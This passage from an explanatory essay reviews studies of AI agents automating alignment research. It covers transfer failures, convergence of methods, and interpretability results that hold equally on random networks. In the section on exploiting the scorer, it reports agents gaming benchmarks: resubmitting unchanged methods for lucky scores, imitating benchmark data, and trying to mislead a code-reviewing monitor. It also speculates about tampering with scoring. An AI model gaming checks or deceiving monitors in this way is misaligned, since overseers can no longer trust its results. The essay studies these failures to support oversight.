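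They also tried one high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's answers is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's initial preferences, and corrects the answers before training. It had scored 0.78 in the original setting. In production, its best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

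Wen and colleagues think the strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's answers, and that a better way of measuring those preferences might have helped, since they had tried only one. The explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the result and have not reported a test of it. The failure shows that a high score on small models can be a poor guide to what works in production, even when the method's mechanism seems sensible, though one failure with one method can't show how often such transfers fail.

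The second study's success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is consistent with this, because the agent searched on the large model directly. That avoids the transfer problem, but each test takes more compute, so the agent can try fewer methods, in this case just over 50.

### Convergence on a few methods

A search can also drift toward a few kinds of method that score well and neglect the rest. Both studies measured this with *Shannon entropy*. An AI model sorted the proposed methods into families, such as self-training or data filtering. If $p_i$ is the share of current proposals in family $i$, the entropy is

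$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy is zero if nine agents all work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one.

In the first study, the agents without directions quickly concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training, while the agents with directions stayed spread out and scored higher. In the second study, diversity declined slightly over a typical run while scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. The jailbreak teams became especially uniform, with entropy near 0.4 bits by the second half of their runs, about what it would be if ten of every eleven proposals came from the same family.

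A search that has found the best family should concentrate on it, so low entropy isn't necessarily a failure. The measure also ignores differences within a family, which may be large. In the second study, scores reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of a run, so much of the later work probably refined methods that already did well.

Convergence is more worrying when the score can't distinguish a good family of methods from one that merely suits the benchmarks. The 98% of sycophancy proposals that used one published approach would all share any hidden weakness in it, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the weakness. A human team that read the same papers might also converge, but people with different training would be less likely to than copies of one model.

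Chen and colleagues tried to counter this with the novelty filter described earlier. With the filter, an AI judge rated the winning methods as much more novel, at 64 out of 100 rather than 39 for sycophancy and 66 rather than 42 for power seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. But the effect on safety was mixed, and in audits the novel method for sycophancy was only slightly safer than the untrained model. The filter therefore seems useful for widening a search, but not for identifying which of the new methods are good.

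The agents' methods also became more complicated during the search. This could be a sign of overfitting, because every added part is another chance to exploit a quirk of the test data. In the second study, complexity rose for all ten failures. More complex methods tended to score higher, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation was weaker or reversed. In the first study, complexity rose early on and then levelled off while scores continued to improve. Wen and colleagues report that their agents often tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the others.

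### Exploiting the scorer

The agents in both studies sometimes raised their scores in ways the researchers had not intended. In the first study, some found patterns in the data that predicted the right answers without the weak teacher. Others tried many random variations and kept those that happened to score best, or used the scorer's feedback to learn about the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and after they blocked some, the agents found new ones.

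Some exploits in the mathematics and coding tasks also worked on test questions meant to expose them. These questions differed from the training questions (they came from a different source in mathematics and were harder in coding), but they contained the same patterns that the exploits relied on. Partly for this reason, Wen and colleagues used those two tasks only to check methods found elsewhere.

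Chen and colleagues had stricter rules. A program reviewed each method's code before training, and another later searched the agents' records for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewing program. Some cases fell into more than one group.

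A low rate of exploits among all methods doesn't guarantee a low rate among the winners. If an exploit were ten times as likely as a legitimate method to reach the top, 2.4% of the proposals would make up about 20% of the winners. In this study, only one of the 39 reached the top three because of its failure, through a lucky resubmission, and none became a reported method.

The 2.4% covers only the cases that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimized harder for a high score might cherry-pick results or tamper with the scoring. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic might also have escaped notice if it had given itself less credit.

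A system can also make biased choices without breaking any rule. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined how two AI research systems choose which of their candidate experiments to report. When the test results agreed with the training and validation results, the systems picked the candidate with the best training and validation results about 80% of the time. When the test results favoured other candidates, that share fell to 43.5% for one system and 31.5% for the other. The systems were using test results to choose a winner, so the winner's test score was not a fair estimate of its performance.

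### Theory as a check and as an excuse

A theory of how a method works can expose an exploit, because it makes predictions beyond the score. For example, a method that learns from a weak teacher should get much worse if the teacher's answers are replaced with random ones, whereas one that relies on a pattern in the dataset would score about as well as before. This test takes little effort and doesn't require researchers to guess which pattern the agent has found.

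But a theory can also make people less suspicious than they should be. Suppose a reviewer thinks that one in 20 methods of a certain kind will truly succeed and one in 40 will get a high score through an exploit. The reviewer should then suspect that a third of the high scores are exploits. If a theory convinces the reviewer that half of the methods will succeed, the suspected share drops to about 5%. That is sensible if the theory is right, but if it is wrong, a third of the high scores are still exploits and the reviewer sees much less reason to look for them.

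This risk is greater in alignment than in chemistry, because many alignment theories are loose enough to fit almost any good result. For example, the agents claimed that their best method for reducing deception works because its paired examples teach the model to respond to truth. The method's high score is consistent with this explanation, but also with the model learning some simpler cue, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence by itself.

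### Plausible explanations of random networks

The danger is clearest in *interpretability*, the study of how AI models work internally. Many interpretability methods produce explanations in ordinary language, and people can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. Researchers can test for this by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find.

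Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A language model writes an explanation of a feature, such as "words about travel", based on the words that activate it. The explanation scores highly if it helps a language model identify which other words activate the feature.

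The researchers compared trained language models with versions whose weights they had randomised. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores weren't completely meaningless, since the method failed when the researchers fed a model random noise instead of consistent representations of words. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, and the features seem to reflect that structure.

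The features differed in a way the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few specific words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. An explanation of a feature in a random network can therefore accurately describe what activates it, but it becomes a false positive when someone presents it as evidence of what the model has learned.

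A positive result is informative only if true hypotheses pass the test more often than false ones. If explanations of random networks pass about as often as explanations of trained ones, passing is almost no evidence that an explanation describes something the network learned. An agent that generated a million explanations and kept the highest-scoring ones would then have little idea which of them mattered.

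*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures across several types of methods. In the 2009 experiment behind its title, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on a randomised language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Both a simple correlation analysis and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity seemed to find information about whether a review was positive.

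A correction for multiple comparisons removes the weak correlations, but several incompatible explanations may still fit a network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network.

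More searching doesn't help here, because the test can't separate the candidates. A larger hypothesis space makes the problem worse by adding more explanations that happen to fit. Theory can narrow the choice, for instance by favouring simpler explanations, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper by Méloux and colleagues, points out that many incompatible explanations can still remain.

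### Errors that reviewers miss

Where no automatic test exists, people have to judge the research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because they expect training on human approval to remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 46 errors and miss 14. After further training, the agents make only 5 obvious errors but still make 10 subtle ones. Reviewers now find 5 or 6 and miss 9 or 10. The errors they find have fallen by almost 90%, while those they miss have fallen by only about a third. The research is better, but not by as much as it seems. If training also makes the remaining errors harder to spot, the research could even get worse.

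Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no human would, which reviewers don't think to look for, and that agents can produce more research than people have time to check carefully. Eventually, they write, agents may use arguments people can't follow. Wen and colleagues report that they could still understand their agents' ideas, but they expect ideas to become harder to understand if developers reward only results.

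Agents' errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share their training. Suppose ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least one in ten. Someone who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident, even after checking every paper correctly.

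Other sciences often correct such mistakes through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because the experiment that reveals the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

The argument is strongest for research that nobody can score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner replied in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the second study, that in their work "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version calls the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead of objective, which is more accurate. A persuasive report can't raise an agent's score on a fixed benchmark, so the reply answers the argument about human approval.

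It doesn't remove human judgement, though. People chose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark runs show how much depends on that choice. Some of the benchmarks and all of the audits also used AI judges, which may share the agents' blind spots. Someone also has to decide what a good score implies about a model's real-world behaviour. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to score. Bowkis and colleagues add that the problem would spread if agents began to design the benchmarks too, because a flaw in a benchmark affects every method that agents optimise against it.

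### Possible remedies

*Fresh datasets* are the most direct remedy for lucky scores. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new data, and Hu and Tang found that 64 unused examples were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take nearly 600 examples, about nine times as many. A dataset also stops being fresh once the search starts to use its results, so researchers need a steady supply. New data can still share a flaw with the old, as the mathematics and coding tasks did.

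Writing a method down before seeing the result makes it harder to invent a rationale afterwards. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training, and the system then locked the text. A method can still win by luck, because a search can pick the best-scoring of 150 locked papers. The papers also included no expected results, so a disappointing score couldn't contradict them. They would be a stronger check if agents had to predict the size of the improvement and name a situation in which the method should fail.

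*Null models* show what a search finds when there is nothing to find. In interpretability, this means running the same analysis on a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some versions take very little computing, and that 20 random networks are enough for a result to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The paper calls this a low bar because two incompatible explanations can both do better than chance. A similar check for training methods would score the untrained model 150 times and record the best result. Any method that doesn't clearly beat that result may have got its score by luck.

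*Outcome forecasters* would predict whether a method will work before anyone tests it. Chen and colleagues suggest training such models so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. A forecaster is a form of prior knowledge, so by the break-even rule it becomes more valuable as experiments become more expensive. It could also flag suspicious results, because a method that does far better than predicted should be checked. But a forecaster trained on past scores learns to predict scores rather than whether a method works. If earlier winners had exploited the benchmarks, it would recommend similar methods and fail to flag their high scores. Its training data should therefore come from tests that earlier searches did not optimise against.

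Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to measure how many errors get past human reviewers, which none of these remedies does. One agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a separate team, with help from other agents, would try to find them. Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make by accident, so the share the team finds would be only a rough guide. But the researchers would know how many errors were planted, whereas they don't know how many errors real research contains.
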